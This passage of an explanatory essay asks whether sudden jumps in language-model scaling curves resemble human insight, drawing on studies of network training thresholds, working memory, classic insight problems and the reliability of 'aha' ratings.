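Löwe and colleagues also produced a curve much like a scaling curve. They varied the amount of noise in training and counted how many networks switched at each level. Without noise none did, and with enough noise they all did. Each point on the curve comes from different networks, but the curve reflects sudden changes within individual networks. This is about the best case for the analogy, but the researchers knew about those changes only because they had followed each network through the task.

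Thresholds also explain some jumps across scale. The minimum number of layers a task needs is a poor match for the dot networks' threshold, because no network crosses it during ordinary training. The pretraining loss at which performance starts to improve is a better match, because one model can cross it as it trains.

But even the loss threshold connects a scaling curve to training, but not yet to insight. The dot experiment did not measure any quantity in people's brains that builds up and passes a threshold. Löwe and colleagues suggest that noise and something like their penalty may play a part in the brain, but they say their model was not meant to be biologically realistic.

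Thresholds are also very common. In an election where parties need 5% of the vote to enter parliament, a party with 4.9% gets no seats and a party with 5.1% gets several, but this has nothing to do with insight. Some jumps across scale and some sudden changes in learning both involve a threshold, but that similarity is too general to make insight a better comparison than many others.

### A difference in the capacity for insight

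The remaining analogy compares small and large models with people who differ in their ability to solve insight problems, so it doesn't require an event in which a person or model changes. In one such problem, people have to make four equilateral triangles from six matchsticks, which is impossible on a flat table but easy with a pyramid. If people with less of some mental capacity usually fail and people with more of it usually succeed, the difference between them would correspond to the difference between a small model and a large one.

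Psychologists have looked for such a capacity in working memory, which holds and rearranges information during a task. Nęcka, Żak and Gruszka (2016), in *Insightful Imagery is Related to Working Memory Updating*, gave 89 young men 31 insight problems and a test called the n-back. Participants in this test see a series of two-digit numbers and press a key when a number matches the one two places earlier or, in a harder version, four places earlier. Scores on the n-back shared up to 30% of their variance with scores on the insight problems, even when the researchers controlled for intelligence test scores.

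Other results vary widely. Nęcka and colleagues describe a study in which success on eight insight problems had correlations of 0.39 and 0.51 with two measures of working memory. Another study, which used a carefully chosen set of problems, found no significant correlation with one measure and a correlation of only 0.23 with the other, which predicted success on analytical problems equally well. In a third, counting tones while solving problems interfered with analytical problems but not with insight problems. Some researchers think a large working memory can hinder insight by encouraging complicated strategies.

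Nęcka and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to short or narrow sets of problems and to working-memory tests that measure several things at once. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* also reports contradictory findings. In one study it describes, working memory was equally related to insight and non-insight problems, but divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas, was related only to success on insight problems.

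Some evidence suggests that people who solve more insight problems differ from others in working memory, although the relation is probably not specific to insight. These studies report correlations, which do not show that success rises steeply at a particular level of working memory. Researchers also cannot set a person's working memory as engineers set the size of a network. The analogy still broadly holds, because it compares individuals with one another and implies nothing about how any of them changed.

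### Solving without insight

The analogy with insight has a further problem, because people often solve insight problems without having an insight. In one such problem, the area of a lake covered by water lilies doubles every day, and the lilies take 60 days to cover the whole lake. The solver has to say when they cover half of it. Many people halve 60 and answer 30. Someone who then realizes that the lake must be half covered one day before it is full, on day 59, has probably restructured the problem. But a person who is used to exponential growth may see the answer at once, and another may work backward from day 60 one step at a time.

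*Insight Is Not in the Problem* (Webb, Little and Cropper, 2016) argues against identifying insight by the type of problem. It cites a study of three classic insight problems in which people reported an insight for only 51.9% of their correct solutions. In the paper's own first experiment, students rated the strength of their insight from 0 to 100. The average was 45 for classic insight problems, 35 for problems that psychologists had classified as not requiring insight, and 31 for three-word association puzzles.

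Friedlander and Fine (2018), in *The Penny Drops*, describe circular reasoning in much of the older research. Psychologists defined insight problems as problems that require insight, then counted every correct solution as a case of insight. In their view, whether an insight occurs depends on both the problem and what the solver brings to it. They cite a study of highly skilled anagram solvers in which 47% of solutions came to mind immediately and 26% came from working through combinations step by step. Only the remaining 27% came suddenly after failed attempts, the pattern closest to the traditional description of insight.

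A group that solves more insight problems than another has therefore not necessarily had more insights, because its members could more often start with the right idea. Two groups could also solve equally many problems while one has far more insights.

### What "aha" ratings measure

One remedy is to ask solvers whether they had an "aha" moment, but recent work raises doubts about what their answers mean. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles with matchsticks and coins. Before solving each puzzle, the students described the first move they considered, and after entering a solution, they rated from 1 to 5 how much it felt like an aha moment. If the feeling comes from restructuring, it should be strongest in people who started with the wrong move and later found the right solution.

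Students' aha ratings were highest when their first move was already correct. They also gave higher ratings to correct solutions than to incorrect ones on all four puzzles. Wiley and Miller conclude that people infer an aha from several cues, such as pleasure at finding an answer or how easily it came, and that only some of these cues reflect how they solved the problem.

The same experiment shows how often people solve such puzzles without first going wrong:

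| Puzzle | Solved after a correct first move | Solved after a wrong first move |
|---|---|---|
| First matchstick sum | 66 | 37 |
| Second matchstick sum | 45 | 95 |
| Triangle of coins | 78 | 12 |
| Matchstick fish | 29 | 20 |

In total, 218 of the 382 correct solutions, or 57%, followed a correct first move. The second matchstick sum was the only problem that students usually solved after a mistaken first move, as expected. Wiley and Miller acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, because some students may have restructured the problem before they reported their first move.

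In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) found that aha reports are not specific to problem solving either. They asked 64 students to solve word puzzles and to list members of categories such as fruits or things made of wood. The students said whether each response was an aha and, if so, how strong it felt. The researchers expected stronger ahas for the puzzles but found no difference in strength. Most people would not call thinking of another fruit an insight, even if it comes to mind suddenly.

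The ratings still have some use despite these findings. Wiley and Miller review studies in which people repeatedly rated which parts of a problem mattered for its solution. In some, people whose ratings changed suddenly also reported stronger ahas, but another study found no such relation. Wiley and Miller recommend that researchers track how people solve a problem, for example by recording their first moves, because the number of correct solutions cannot show whether anyone had an insight.

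The same advice applies to language models. Researchers could make a scaling curve more relevant to insight by testing models on new puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the 30 days in the lily problem. If small models mostly gave the tempting answer and large ones the correct one, the curve would show which models succeed on problems that often mislead people. But a large model that answered correctly at once would be most like the students whose first move was right, who may have had no mistaken view to restructure.
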